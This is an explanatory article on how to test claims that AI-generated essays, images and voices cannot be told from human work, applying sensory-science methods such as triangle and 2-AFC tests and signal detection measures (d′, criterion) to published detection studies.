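# How to test claims that AI output is indistinguishable from human work

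## What it means to say AI output cannot be told from human work

Researchers have run many experiments to find out whether people can tell AI-generated essays, pictures and voices from human ones. Usually, a researcher shows judges a set of texts, images or recordings, some made by people and some by an AI system, asks where each one came from and counts the correct answers. If the judges do about as well as they would by tossing a coin, the researcher generally concludes that people cannot tell the difference.

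The Arizona Daily Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) states its conclusion in its title. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reported on a Villanova University study by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg and described AI texts as "virtually indistinguishable" from human ones. For images, Das's data note for the research group Epoch AI, *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, called that figure "close to chance". *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and concluded that people on average do not reliably beat chance.

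A score near chance can mean that judges perceive no difference, or that the test was too small or too poorly designed to detect the differences they do perceive. Sensory science, which studies how people perceive products by taste, smell, sight, touch and hearing, has faced the same problem with recipes for about eighty years, and its rules for declaring two products alike require much more than a score near chance.

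### What the claim has to name

Whether AI output is indistinguishable from human work depends on who is judging it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a paper on book reviews that accuse writers of using AI, cites earlier evidence that 4,600 participants in six experiments scored 50–52% on AI-written self-presentations, while annotators who use language models daily for their own writing identify AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy. Ramos includes a sharper contrast within one genre, the personal statement that applicants write for professional training. Karakash and colleagues found that eight spine surgery faculty and fellows could not tell AI statements from human ones. Goodman and colleagues had only two raters, for a physical therapy programme, but they identified the AI statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, which is too high to be guesswork.

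Test results depend on the items as much as on the judges. Das reports about 71% accuracy on images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney, against 54% for models released since 2025. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, by Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, analysed about 287,000 judgments from Microsoft's online quiz "Real or Not" and found that players did best on human portraits and struggled with landscapes. The AI system's setup can also change the result. In the University of Michigan interview *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), a researcher says readers with graduate training in creative writing usually preferred the human text when the AI had only instructions and a few examples. After the AI was trained further on a particular author's books, they often preferred its text. That experiment measured preference rather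 than detection, but in both cases a finding about "AI writing" is about one system, set up in one way, and one batch of its output. The sample may also be small, as in the Villanova study, which used six stories.

Results also depend on the task and its conditions. In an experiment with 21 women, which Ramos includes, Kober and colleagues had participants converse in text with an AI and with a human experimenter. Participants who had been warned that their partner might be a chatbot got 85% right. Those without the warning got 52%, which would count as "indistinguishable" in most headlines.

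The part studies most often omit is the margin, the largest difference that would not matter for the purpose at hand. A magazine editor who wants to know whether readers will notice a synthetic illustration can probably treat 54% correct answers as equivalent to the 50% expected from guessing. A psychologist who replaces a human actor in an experiment with a chatbot needs a smaller margin, since the deception may fail if even one participant in ten notices.

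A fully specified claim might be that adults recruited online, who read one 500-word story at a time and know that half of the stories come from a given model, name the source correctly less than 55% of the time. A researcher can test this claim and may find that it is false.

### Telling apart, liking, and being as good

In the first study of *Bot or not*, a preprint on AI fiction, 1,498 adults each read one story written by either a person or AI. The researchers told half of them that a person had written it and the other half that ChatGPT had. Readers rated the AI story as higher in quality and more absorbing, but both ratings were higher when they believed a person had written the story. In two further studies, 905 adults guessed where stories came from and did no better than chance. The researchers conclude in the abstract that AI programs "can generate human-level creative work".

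That conflates three claims. The first is that judges cannot tell the sources apart, which concerns perception. The second is that they like both equally, which concerns taste and was false here, since they liked the AI story more. The third is that the work is equally good, which depends on some standard for the work itself. Neither the judges' guesses about the source nor their ratings provide that standard.

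People may notice a difference between AI output and human work and still prefer the AI version. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) compared real answers from question-and-answer sites with AI answers that they had revised to cut excessive explanation. Judges preferred the revised AI answers in 67.4% of pairs, even though they more often took the real answers to be the human ones. People may also miss serious errors, since a radiology report that names the wrong vertebra can read just like a correct one. Zanardo and colleagues, also in the review by Ramos, found that some AI-written reports on spinal scans were indistinguishable from human ones, particularly for non-specialists, but only a comparison with the scans could show whether the reports were accurate.

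Ratings can even count against a claim that nobody can tell. Il Foglio gives the advantage of the AI stories as 6% for quality and 8% for engagement. Readers who consistently rate one set of stories higher perceive some difference between the sets, even if they have no idea which set is the AI's. (With six stories, of course, the difference may lie in the particular stories and have little to do with who wrote them.)

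Sensory scientists keep these matters separate. Lawless (2013), in *Quantitative Sensory Analysis*, writes that a company asks whether a new product is the same as the existing one, what its perceived characteristics are, and whether consumers will like it. Each question has its own method and its own kind of panel. The field's "central dogma," as he calls it, is that the method must match the objective, so researchers don't ask a trained analytical panel whether it likes the product.

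### A brewer's problem

Discrimination testing, the branch of sensory science that tests only whether people can tell two products apart, developed in the drinks industry. Heymann's *A personal history of sensory science* (2019) gives the typical example of a company that wants to change the sweetener in its soda without consumers noticing. The best-known method is the triangle test, in which a judge gets three samples, two of them identical, and has to pick the odd one out. By Heymann's account, the Seagram distillery in Louisville invented it in 1941 and the Carlsberg brewery in Copenhagen did so independently in 1943, although The Oxford Companion to Beer's *triangular taste test* (2012) dates its first use at Carlsberg to 1923. Breweries still use it mostly to check whether people can taste a change of ingredient or process in the finished beer.

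A study of AI output has the same form. It compares a substitute with an original, and somebody wants the substitute to pass. Asking people whether they would notice the difference is of little use, so the test gives them a task with a right answer. The drinks companies also had a strong reason to make the task fair, because a firm that wrongly concludes that nobody will notice may lose its customers. This is why the routine that Lawless describes uses separate booths, random three-digit codes on the samples, equal portions at equal temperatures, and panels of about 40 to 80 people. The larger panels are for showing that two products are equivalent.

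The soda analogy is limited because cans from one recipe taste nearly the same, while stories from one language model may differ greatly. A test of AI output therefore needs enough items as well as enough judges.

### Twelve correct answers out of thirty

The guessing rate is the share of answers that would be correct by luck alone. It is one half when a judge chooses between two answers and one third in a triangle test. PetaPixel's *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images* (2025) reported on the Microsoft quiz, in which players gave the right answer 62% of the time. That figure is the share of answers that were correct, not the share of people who can recognize AI images. If some players always saw the difference and the rest always guessed, with a guessing rate of one half, a score of 62% would mean that 24 players in 100 saw the difference and half of the other 76 guessed correctly.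 This split is useful for interpreting a score, but Christensen (2023), in *Statistical methodology for sensory discrimination tests and its implementation in sensR*, a guide to a software package for such tests, warns that it is almost always unrealistic because ability comes in degrees.

Suppose that in a small triangle test, 30 judges each read three short texts, two from one source and one from the other, and 12 correctly pick the odd one out. Guessing would give 10 correct answers on average. The two extra correct answers could come from chance or from a real ability to tell the sources apart.

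The standard analysis starts with a null hypothesis, which here is that no judge perceives any difference, so each has a one-in-three chance of being right. The p-value is the probability of getting at least as many correct answers as the judges did if the null hypothesis is true. For 12 correct answers out of 30, it is about 0.28. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05, which in this test would take at least 15 correct answers. The result is therefore not significant, and a hasty author writes that readers could not distinguish AI text from human text.

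A confidence interval gives a better idea of what the panel has shown. It is the range of true success rates that fit the data reasonably well, calculated so that it would contain the true rate in at least 95% of repeated experiments. With the exact method that Christensen describes, the interval for 12 correct answers out of 30 is about 23% to 59%. The lower end is below the guessing rate, so perhaps nobody can tell the difference. The upper end corresponds to 39% of judges seeing it, or nearly 12 people on this panel. The best estimate is that 10% see it, which would mean three judges who see the difference and 27 who guess, nine of them correctly.

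"Not significant" means that the data are compatible with no difference, but they may also be compatible with a sizeable minority of judges who can tell. If one judge in five could tell, a panel of 30 would reach the 15 correct answers needed for significance only a little over 40% of the time, so the experiment would miss the difference more often than not. With 300 judges and the same 40% of answers correct, the p-value falls to about 0.01 solely because there is more evidence.

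This gives a careless researcher an odd advantage, because a small or sloppy study is more likely to end in "indistinguishable". Lawless calls a simple failure to find a significant difference "weak evidence", and names poor testing and too few judges as possible causes alongside a true lack of difference. The studies that Ramos collected include several such conclusions from six, seven or eight judges. In one of them, Wachholz and colleagues asked six coaches and recreational athletes about half-marathon training plans and concluded that even professional coaches often cannot recognize an AI plan. Accuracy was 67%. With six judges as the sample size, which is how Ramos calculates his intervals, the range is roughly 30% to 90%. (It is a cautious calculation if each judge assessed several plans, but it is not far off as a warning.)

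*Can Humans Tell?* (2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news texts from 1,054 people, found no significant difference between the scores for human and machine text (p = .38), and concluded that machine text was "not detectable". A non-significant p-value does not establish that. The size of the difference is better evidence. It was 0.04 standard deviations, and with this many judgments a true average difference much above 0.12 would be surprising. Some people may still be able to tell the texts apart even if the average person cannot. In the same data, accuracy rose with participants' self-reported familiarity with fake news, with a correlation of .35. This would not be expected if everyone were guessing, unless the mix of items happened to favor people who answer "AI" more readily.

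### The distance between two sources

The percentage of correct answers depends on the kind of test as well as on what judges perceive, so sensory scientists often prefer a measure that doesn't depend on the kind of test, called sensitivity (written d′ and pronounced "d-prime"). It assumes that each item leaves a judge with an impression somewhere on a line from "seems human" to "seems AI-made". Impressions vary because some people write stiffly, some AI texts are lively, and a tired judge reads differently from a fresh one. The model treats the impressions from human items as one bell curve and those from AI items as another. Sensitivity is the distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations (the typical spread of a curve).

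```
                      human                AI
                     ooooooo             xxxxxxx
                  ooo       ooo       xxx       xxx
                oo             oo   xx             xx
              oo                 o*x                 xx
            oo                  xx oo                  xx
         ooo                 xxx     ooo                 xxx
      ooo                 xxx           ooo                 xxx
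 ooooo               xxxxx                 ooooo               xxxxx
---------------------------------------------------------------------
                        |<----- d' = 2 ---->|
 seems human                                            seems AI-made
```

When d′ is zero, the curves coincide and a judge can only guess. In the picture, d′ is 2. A judge who draws a line halfway between the peaks and answers "AI" for everything to the right of it is correct about 84% of the time. The mistakes come from the overlap between the curves. If d′ is 1, the same strategy is correct about 69% of the time.

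With d′ still at 1, the same judges would score 76% if they had to pick the AI item from a human item and an AI item shown side by side. In a triangle test they would score only 42%, because they have to compare three impressions without knowing what kind of difference to look for. A triangle score can therefore be close to guessing even when the difference is fairly plain in another test. For the panel of 30, the best estimate of d′ is about 0.9, and the confidence interval runs from zero to just over 1.9, which is very nearly the picture above.

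## Choosing the comparison: triangle, paired and single-item tests

The same judges can score 76% in one task and 42% in another, so a percentage of correct answers means little unless the researcher names the task. Anyone who wants to conclude that AI output is "indistinguishable" from human work can get much closer to that result by choosing a hard task.

### Seven tests

Suppose a travel website wants to know whether readers can tell AI-written hotel reviews from reviews by guests. It has a few hundred of each, all about 100 words long.

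In a triangle test the judge reads three reviews, either two human and one AI or two AI and one human, and has to name the odd one out, guessing if necessary. The odd one can come first, second or third, which gives six arrangements, and the researcher uses each equally often across the panel.

The duo-trio test also needs three reviews, but the researcher labels one as the reference. The judge reads it and decides which of the other two is more like it. Only one of those two comes from the same source as the reference, so the guessing rate is one half. In a tetrad test, the judge gets four reviews, two from each source, and sorts them into two pairs. There are three ways to pair four items and only one is right, so the guessing rate is one third.

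The researcher can run all three of these tests without mentioning AI, but in forced-choice tests the judges have to know which property to look for. In 2-AFC (two-alternative forced choice), the judge reads one human review and one AI review and says which is the AI's. In 3-AFC, the judge answers the same question about two human reviews and one AI review. The researcher never includes a second AI review, because the question would then have two right answers.

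In a same-different test, the judge reads two reviews and says whether they come from the same source. In half of the pairs, they do. Ennis, Palen and Mullen (1988), in *A Multidimensional Stochastic Theory of Similarity*, describe one way a judge might decide, by answering "different" whenever the distance between two impressions exceeds a threshold. Since impressions vary from moment to moment, even two identical items will sometimes seem different. In their examples, a judge calls identical items "same" 80% to 90% of the time.

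In the single-item test, which sensory scientists call "A or not A", judges see one item at a time and say whether it is an A. Wichchukit and O'Mahony (2010) point out in *A Transfer of Technology from Engineering*, a review of signal detection theory in food science, that the test has no fixed protocol. Judges may taste only A beforehand, or both A and not-A, and in some versions they taste A again before every sample as a reminder. Researchers who show people one text at a time and ask whether a person or an AI wrote it are running this test, usually without reference samples.

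Some judges are more inclined than others to answer "AI" or "different", whatever they are shown. This tendency, called the criterion, affects scores on single-item and same-different tests but not on the other five.

### From d′ to a percentage

A psychometric function converts d′ into pc, the probability of a correct answer. Christensen gives the functions for four of the tests, and the one for the tetrad follows from the same model:

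```
2-AFC      pc = Φ(d′/√2)

3-AFC      pc = ∫ φ(z − d′) Φ(z)² dz

duo-trio   pc = 1 − Φ(d′/√2) − Φ(d′/√6) + 2 Φ(d′/√2) Φ(d′/√6)

triangle   pc = 1 − ∫ φ(z) { Φ(k + √3|z|) − Φ(k − √3|z|) } dz
                with k = d′√(2/3)

tetrad     pc = 1 − 2 ∫ φ(z) { 2 Φ(z) Φ(z − d′) − Φ(z − d′)² } dz
```

φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of its area to the left of z. The integrals run from −∞ to ∞, and |z| is the absolute value of z.

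In 2-AFC the judge picks whichever review seems more AI-like. The AI review's impression is d′ higher on average, and the difference between the two impressions has a standard deviation of √2, so the judge picks the AI review with probability Φ(d′/√2). In 3-AFC the judge is correct only if the AI review seems more AI-like than both human reviews. If the AI review's impression has the value z, the probability that both human reviews fall below it is Φ(z)², and the integral averages this probability over all the values z might take.

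For the duo-trio test, suppose the reference is human. The judge picks the review that seems closer to the reference. Whether this is the human review depends on two statements. The first is that the AI review seems more AI-like than the human review, and the second is that the midpoint between the two impressions lies on the AI side of the reference. The judge picks the human review if both statements are true or both are false. The statements are true with probabilities Φ(d′/√2) and Φ(d′/√6), respectively, and the formula adds the probabilities of the two cases.

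A triangle test is harder still, because the judge finds the odd review only if it seems more different from each of the two matching reviews than they seem from each other. In a tetrad test, both AI reviews must seem more AI-like than both human ones, or both must seem less so.

Researchers can analyse all seven tests with *sensR*, free software by Christensen and Brockhoff (2023). The percentages of correct answers are as follows.

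| Test | Guessing rate | d′ = 0.5 | d′ = 1 | d′ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2-AFC | 50% | 64% | 76% | 92% |
| 3-AFC | 33% | 48% | 63% | 87% |
| Tetrad | 33% | 38% | 49% | 78% |
| Duo-trio | 50% | 52% | 58% | 75% |
| Triangle | 33% | 36% | 42% | 60% |
| Single item, at best | 50% | 60% | 69% | 84% |
| Same-different, at best | 50% | 51% | 56% | 68% |

"At best" means that half of the items (or pairs) are of each kind and the judge draws the line between the two answers in the best place. The same-different row also assumes that judges go by the distance between the items. If they instead classified each review as human or AI and then compared the labels, they would reach 73% at a d′ of 2. Wichchukit and O'Mahony report that tasters rarely do this. In one study, four judges completed more than 2,000 same-different tests with faintly salty and plain water, and all four were still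 judging by distance at the end. Readers may behave differently because, unlike "faintly salty", "AI" and "human" are ready-made labels.

For claims of indistinguishability, the d′ = 0.5 column matters most. At that level, a 2-AFC panel scores 14 points above guessing and a triangle panel only about two. Christensen notes that the triangle and duo-trio curves are flat where d′ is zero, so a small difference barely changes the score. Players of Microsoft's image quiz were right 62% of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.6 if they had no bias towards either answer and if players and images were all alike (which they were not). The same people would score about 67% with a real and a generated image side by side. In a triangle test they would score 37%, close enough to the 33% expected from guessing that a researcher would probably conclude they could not tell the images apart.

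### The strongest and the odd one

Sensory scientists knew about this gap before they could explain it. Tasters who failed a triangle test, and so were classed as nondiscriminators, would then correctly pick the strongest of the same three samples. Guessing gives a one-in-three chance of being right on either question, so the tasters should have done equally badly on both. This became known as the paradox of discriminatory nondiscriminators.

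The Dutch psychologist Jan Frijters solved it in 1979 by examining how the judge must use the three impressions to decide. According to his 2022 obituary in *Chemical Senses*, his account of these decision rules later helped form the basis of international testing standards.

Suppose a judge rates three reviews on a scale from 0 (surely human) to 10 (surely AI), giving the two human reviews 2 and 5 and the AI review 6. If asked which review is the AI's, the judge correctly picks the one with the highest rating. If asked for the odd one out, the judge wrongly picks the human review at 2, because the other two are close together at 5 and 6. The judge's impressions are the same in both cases, but picking the highest rating (sensory scientists call this skimming) makes better use of them than comparing distances does.

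In *Three-stimulus procedures in olfactory psychophysics*, Frijters (1980) then tested the explanation on 18 employees of a poultry research institute. They sniffed sets of three paper strips dipped in linalyl acetate, a fragrance chemical. Each set combined a standard concentration with one of six others. On separate occasions, Frijters asked them to pick the odd strip, the strongest and the weakest. Averaged over the six concentrations, they picked the odd strip correctly 47% of the time and the strongest or weakest strip correctly 65% of the time.

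When Frijters converted the scores to d′ using the function for each task, most of the gap disappeared. For every tenfold change in concentration, d′ rose by 3.9 units in the odd-strip task and by 3.6 in the other two. He found no significant difference between these slopes and concluded that d′ does not depend on the instruction. Many AI studies make the same weak inference from a non-significant result, and his standard errors are consistent with an odd-strip slope nearly 30% steeper than the other. Still, the judges did far worse at finding the odd strip before the conversion and slightly better after it, so the decision rules account for essentially all of the paradox.

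If readers consistently prefer the AI text in one task but cannot pick it out in another, it does not follow that they have an unconscious feel for AI writing, because the tasks may differ in difficulty. In an earlier experiment, people who received two samples of distilled water and one of tap water chose the tap water as their favorite more consistently than they identified it as the odd one. Some researchers took this as a sign that preference is more sensitive than judgment. *Preference gives more consistent judgments than oddity only if the task can be modeled as forced choice* reports a replication with extra conditions, in which people stated preferences but had to follow the same kind of decision rule as in the odd-one-out task. Under those conditions, the advantage of preference disappeared.

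### One person in five

Headlines tend to put results in terms of people, as in "only one reader in five can tell". The usual way to get such a figure is to calculate the proportion of discriminators, pd, from the probability of a correct answer and the guessing rate, pg:

```
pd = (pc − pg) / (1 − pg)
```

The formula removes the correct answers that guessers would get by luck. It depends on the assumption, described earlier, that each person either always sees the difference or always guesses. If that were true, pd would be the same in every test. But for Frijters's panel of 18 people, pd was 20% when he asked for the odd strip and 47% when he asked the same people for the strongest or weakest.

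With d′ fixed at 1, pd is 52% in 2-AFC, 45% in 3-AFC, 24% in a tetrad test, 16% in a duo-trio test and 13% in a triangle test. A margin stated as pd therefore has no meaning unless it comes with the name of the test. Suppose the travel website accepts up to 20% discriminators. That limit corresponds to a d′ of about 0.36 in 2-AFC but about 1.3 in a triangle test. Judges with a d′ of 1.3 would pick out the AI review 82% of the time if they saw it next to a human one, and few people would call such reviews indistinguishable. Stating the margin as a d′ avoids the problem, and the researcher can still convert it into a percentage for whichever test the panel takes.

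### Knowing what to look for

Forced choice is often the better test for sweetness or saltiness, because everyone knows what "sweeter" means. But to answer "Which of these did an AI write?", a judge needs a theory of what AI writing is like, and that theory may be out of date or wrong.

A judge who doesn't know how AI writing tends to differ from human writing may see clearly that two reviews differ in style and still have to guess which is the AI's. This may partly explain the results of *Bot or not*, where one group of readers rated the AI's story higher than the human one, while others, who guessed where stories came from, did no better than chance. In such cases the 2-AFC score measures knowledge about AI as much as perception, and it may change within months as people get used to how a new model writes.

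Judges with a wrong theory of how AI and human work differ do worse than guessing. Suppose they take every spelling mistake as a sign of a careless machine, but the human writers make more of them. A panel might then get only 70 of 200 pairs right. Guessing would very rarely produce so low a score, so it is sensible to conclude that the judges perceive a difference but mistake which text is human. Standard sensory software hides this. Christensen's model does not allow a true success rate below the guessing rate, so he reports any lower score as a d′ of zero, which looks like perfect indistinguishability. Researchers studying AI output should test both tails and report scores below the guessing rate as they are, without replacing them with zero.

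One way around the problem is to name a property that judges understand. In *TRIG*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had 24 people choose the image with the more realistic texture from each pair, which gave 4,800 judgments. People can do this without knowing how image generators fail. But the result then applies only to texture, and two images with equally realistic texture may still differ in other ways, such as the number of fingers on a hand.

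In triangle, duo-trio and tetrad tests, a judge only has to notice that something is different and needs no theory of what the difference is. This is a great advantage when testing a claim that people notice no difference at all.

### When no two items are alike

The drinks companies could use the triangle test because the two matching samples came out of the same bottle. If a researcher shows judges the same human essay twice alongside an AI essay, they will find the odd one just by noticing the repetition, whoever wrote it. So the matching pair has to be two different essays, and two human essays may well differ more from each other than either does from the AI's. Suppose the texts are reviews, and one human review complains about noise, the other is a honeymoon couple's thank-you note, and the AI's also complains about noise. A judge who sensibly picks the thank-you note as the odd one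 out would be marked wrong.

Irrelevant differences between items can lower scores on triangle and duo-trio tests. Ennis and colleagues treat each item as a point in a space with one dimension for each way items can differ. Suppose that human and AI reviews differ by a d′ of 2, and that reviews also vary on ten dimensions unrelated to the source (mood, type of hotel, sentence length and so on), each as variable as the first. If judges compare reviews on every dimension at once, the triangle score falls from 60% to about 46% and the duo-trio score from 75% to about 62%. The 2-AFC score stays at 92% if the judges know what AI reviews look like, because they can then ignore the irrelevant dimensions. The number ten is arbitrary and real readers do not weigh every difference equally, but the effect clearly favors anyone who wants to claim that the sources are indistinguishable.

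Triangle tests can also mislead when one source is more varied than the other. Suppose all the AI reviews make the same middling impression, while human reviews scatter widely on both sides of it. With two AI reviews and one human review, the judge finds the odd one every time. With two human reviews and one AI review, the AI review usually falls between the other two or near one of them, and the judge picks it only 20% of the time, well below the one-in-three guessing rate. A researcher who used only triangles of the second type would report that the AI reviews are indistinguishable from human ones. Using both types equally gives 60%, which correctly shows that the sources differ.

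Frijters recommended using all six arrangements for a related reason, and objected to an official manual's advice to prefer triangles with two weak samples and one strong one. For AI output, the researcher should also report results separately for triangles with two AI samples and triangles with two human samples. Whether the AI or the human work varies more will depend on the material. On Xu and colleagues' software score for texture realism, the generated images varied more than the photographs, which were fairly uniform.

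Memory is also a problem when the samples are long. A judge can look back and forth between three photographs on a screen, but three short stories of 2,000 words each take more than twenty minutes to read, and by the end the judge is comparing the third story with what they remember of the first. Wichchukit and O'Mahony list fading memories of earlier samples among the sources of noise in taste tests, where the delay is normally much shorter. Order can matter even without a long delay. Frijters included some sets of three identical strips, and when he asked for the strongest, people chose the first strip 43% of the time and the last only 20%, because the nose tires. Readers tire too, but it is unclear whether a tired reader finds a text more or less machine-like. Rotating the order keeps such effects from favoring one source, but it does not restore the lost sensitivity.

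### Making odd-one-out tests usable

The most direct remedy is to match the items, so that the human and AI reviews cover the same hotel, make the same complaint and are the same length. Matching removes many irrelevant differences, but the claim then applies only to AI output written to such a brief.

Frijters suggested changing the instruction to ask which two samples are most similar, because people often report that all three seem different. This wording suits essays, which always differ. Asking instead which two come from the same kind of author steers judges away from the type of hotel, but it also invites them to use their theories about AI, so the triangle test loses some of its advantage over forced choice.

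In a duo-trio test, the researcher can replace the single reference with a set of ten or twenty human reviews. One review tells the judge little about what human reviews have in common. If the set were large enough for judges to know exactly where the human average lies, the score at a d′ of 1 would rise from 58% to 64%, even if they still chose by distance. (The duo-trio formula above no longer applies in that case, because it includes the noise from a single reference.)

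References help in single-item tests too, particularly when judges see examples of both kinds. Wichchukit and O'Mahony describe an experiment with six margarines. In one group of tests, judges began by tasting only A, which they could taste again whenever they liked. In the other, they began by tasting all six products and could not retaste any. Judges did better after tasting all six, perhaps because they had learned how A differed from the rest. The equivalent for AI reviews would be to show judges labeled AI and human examples before the test. These judges would no longer resemble ordinary readers, who have no such training. Their failure would therefore be stronger evidence that the reviews are indistinguishable, but their success would be weaker evidence that ordinary readers can tell them apart.

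A degree-of-difference test accounts for variation within a source by measuring it. Sensory scientists developed it in the 1980s for products that vary from batch to batch. With such products, researchers using an ordinary triangle test can mistake differences between batches for differences between products. In a degree-of-difference test, the judge sees two items and rates how different they are, for example from 0 to 10. Some pairs contain one human item and one AI item, and others contain two human items or two AI items. The same-source pairs show how much difference a judge perceives between items from the same source.

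The mixed pairs need comparing with both baselines, because all three average ratings would be about equal if the two sources were the same. Suppose that pairs of human reviews get an average difference rating of 6, pairs of AI reviews get 2 and mixed pairs get 5. The mixed pairs exceed the average of the two baselines, which is 4, and the baselines are far apart because the AI's reviews all resemble one another. A comparison with the human pairs alone would wrongly pass the AI reviews, because they are rated closer to human reviews than human reviews are to each other. A weakness of this test is that the ratings don't show what the judges found different.

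Xu and colleagues used software to compare images against a same-source baseline. They measured how far the output of a dozen image generators lay from a reference set of photographs, and how far a second set of photographs lay from the same reference. On their texture measure, the two sets of photographs were 0.105 apart and the nearest generator was at 0.438. But on the Fréchet Inception Distance, a widely used score for generated images, a generator called RAR-XXL was slightly closer to the reference (1.482) than the second set of photographs was (1.491). This contradicts their statement that the two real sets were the closest pair under every measure they tried. On the texture measure, RAR-XXL was more than nine times as far from the reference as the second set of photographs was. A baseline therefore shows how large a difference is only on the chosen scale. The same holds when people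 rate "overall difference", since they may be thinking mainly of the subject.

### Which test for which claim

The choice should follow from the situation in which someone might notice the AI output.

| Claim | Test | What to watch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A reader who comes across one item will not recognize it as AI | Single item, without references | Judges may lean towards one answer |
| Someone who has a human and an AI item side by side cannot say which is the AI's | 2-AFC | Scores below 50% also show a perceived difference |
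| Even people who know AI output well cannot tell | 2-AFC or 3-AFC, after labeled examples from both sources | The result does not describe ordinary readers |
| People notice no difference of any kind | Tetrad or triangle, with short or visual items that match closely | Small differences hardly raise the score |
| An imitation passes as the work of a particular author | Duo-trio with a reference set by that author | One reference is too few |
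| AI items differ from human ones no more than items from one source differ among themselves | Degree of difference, with human pairs and AI pairs as baselines | Raters may attend to the subject and ignore the style |

The tetrad test has the same guessing rate as the triangle test but a higher score at the same d′, so it is usually the better choice when judges can compare four items, as they generally can with images. With stories, even three may be too many, and then only a paired or single-item test is practical. The number of judgments needed also differs greatly between tests and is largest for those whose scores stay close to the guessing rate.

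If there is money for two tests, it makes sense to run 2-AFC and a triangle or tetrad test on the same closely matched items. Suppose a panel scores 50% in 2-AFC and 60% in the triangle test. These scores convert to d′ values of 0 and 2, although both look modest as percentages. The judges perceive a large difference between the sources but cannot tell which is the AI. They will probably need only a few labeled examples to learn this.

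## Separating the ability to tell from the tendency to answer "AI"

Fiedler and Döpke (2025) asked 63 university lecturers whether excerpts in the style of German theses came from a person or an AI. The lecturers recognized 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones. Ramos summarizes this as "only slightly better than chance" and counts the study among 17 that cast doubt on whether people can beat chance.

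This was a single-item test, so the lecturers' readiness to answer "AI" (their criterion) affected their scores. Signal detection analysis measures this criterion separately from sensitivity, the ability to tell AI output from human work.

### Hits and false alarms

A hit is an AI item that a judge calls AI, and a false alarm is a human item that a judge calls AI. The hit rate, H, is the share of AI items that judges call AI, and the false alarm rate, F, is the share of human items that they call AI. The lecturers had a hit rate of 57%. Their false alarm rate was 36%, because that is the share of human texts they failed to recognize. Sensitivity and criterion follow from these two rates:

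```
sensitivity    d′ = z(H) − z(F)
criterion      c  = −½ [ z(H) + z(F) ]
```

The function z turns a share into the point on the standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. For the lecturers, z(57%) is 0.176 and z(36%) is −0.358, so d′ is about 0.53 and c is about 0.09.

In the earlier picture of two overlapping curves, c is the distance from the midpoint between the peaks to the line where the judge starts answering "AI". It is positive if the judge needs stronger signs of AI than at the midpoint, and negative if weaker signs are enough. The lecturers' c was 0.09, so they hardly leaned towards either answer.

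If a judge catches every AI item or never raises a false alarm, z is infinite. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the total numbers of AI and human items, before calculating the rates.

### Was it only slightly better than chance?

Lecturers who perceived no difference and answered "AI" to 36% of all texts would catch 36% of the AI texts. The chance level for the 57% hit rate is therefore 36%, not 50%, and the lecturers scored 21 points above it.

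With a d′ of 0.53, the same lecturers would pick the AI text from a pair about 65% of the time. The uncertainty around d′ comes from this approximation, in which n is the number of judgments of each kind of item and φ is the height of the bell curve:

```
SE(d′)² ≈ H(1 − H) / [ n(AI) φ(z(H))² ]  +  F(1 − F) / [ n(human) φ(z(F))² ]
```

Even if each lecturer had judged only one text of each kind, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.1 to 1.0, provided the answers were independent. That interval excludes zero, and most people would call a difference of 1.0 obvious.

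"Slightly better than chance" is a fair, perhaps even generous, description of how well lecturers would police essays. If 100 of 1,000 essays were AI-written, they would flag 57 of those along with 324 of the 900 human ones, and 85% of their accusations would be wrong. But the study is evidence against the claim that AI texts are indistinguishable from human ones, because lecturers flagged 57% of the AI texts and only 36% of the human ones.

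### Equal ability, unequal detection rates

Many reports give only the share of AI items that judges caught. Here are the lecturers with two invented panels that have exactly the same d′:

| Panel | c | AI texts called AI | Human texts called AI | Correct overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suspicious (invented) | −0.76 | 85% | 69% | 58% |
| The lecturers | 0.09 | 57% | 36% | 60.5% |
| Trusting (invented) | 0.76 | 31% | 15% | 58% |

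A newspaper could report that the suspicious panel catches 85% of AI texts and that the trusting panel mistakes 69% of them for human work. Both statements would be true, even though the two panels are equally good at telling AI texts from human ones.

In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), lay people judged real and synthetic images of the kind that parties submit as legal evidence. They missed 29% of the synthetic receipts, the lowest miss rate of the ten categories, but they also judged 51% of the real receipts to be synthetic. With images of damaged electronics, they missed 43% of the synthetic ones and judged 31% of the real ones to be synthetic. These rates convert to a d′ of about 0.52 for receipts and 0.66 for electronics, so people were worse at telling real from synthetic with receipts than with electronics, even though they caught more of the synthetic receipts.

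Equal detection rates can also hide different abilities. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, had 172 people judge faces, and from the shares they report, these people recognized 57% of the AI faces, exactly the lecturers' rate for texts. But they rejected only 26% of the real faces, and their average d′ was 0.85. (Ivory and colleagues treat human faces as the signal, so their c of −0.24 means a lean towards "human". With the formulas above it would be +0.24. Anyone comparing studies has to check this, because the choice reverses the sign of c and leaves d′ unchanged.)

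### How many of these are fake?

A judge who wants to get as many answers right as possible should take into account how common AI items are. If their share is p, the best criterion under the equal-spread model is

```
c = ln[ (1 − p) / p ] / d′
```

For the lecturers' d′, this gives −0.76 when 60% of the items are AI and +0.76 when 40% are, which are the criteria of the two invented panels. So two equally able panels could report detection rates of 85% and 31% just because one believed that 60% of the texts were AI and the other believed that 40% were. The formula divides by d′, so beliefs about the share matter most when judges can barely tell AI text from human text. If only 20% of the items were AI, a panel with this d′ would do best to call practically everything human. It would be right 80% of the time and catch about 1% of the AI texts.

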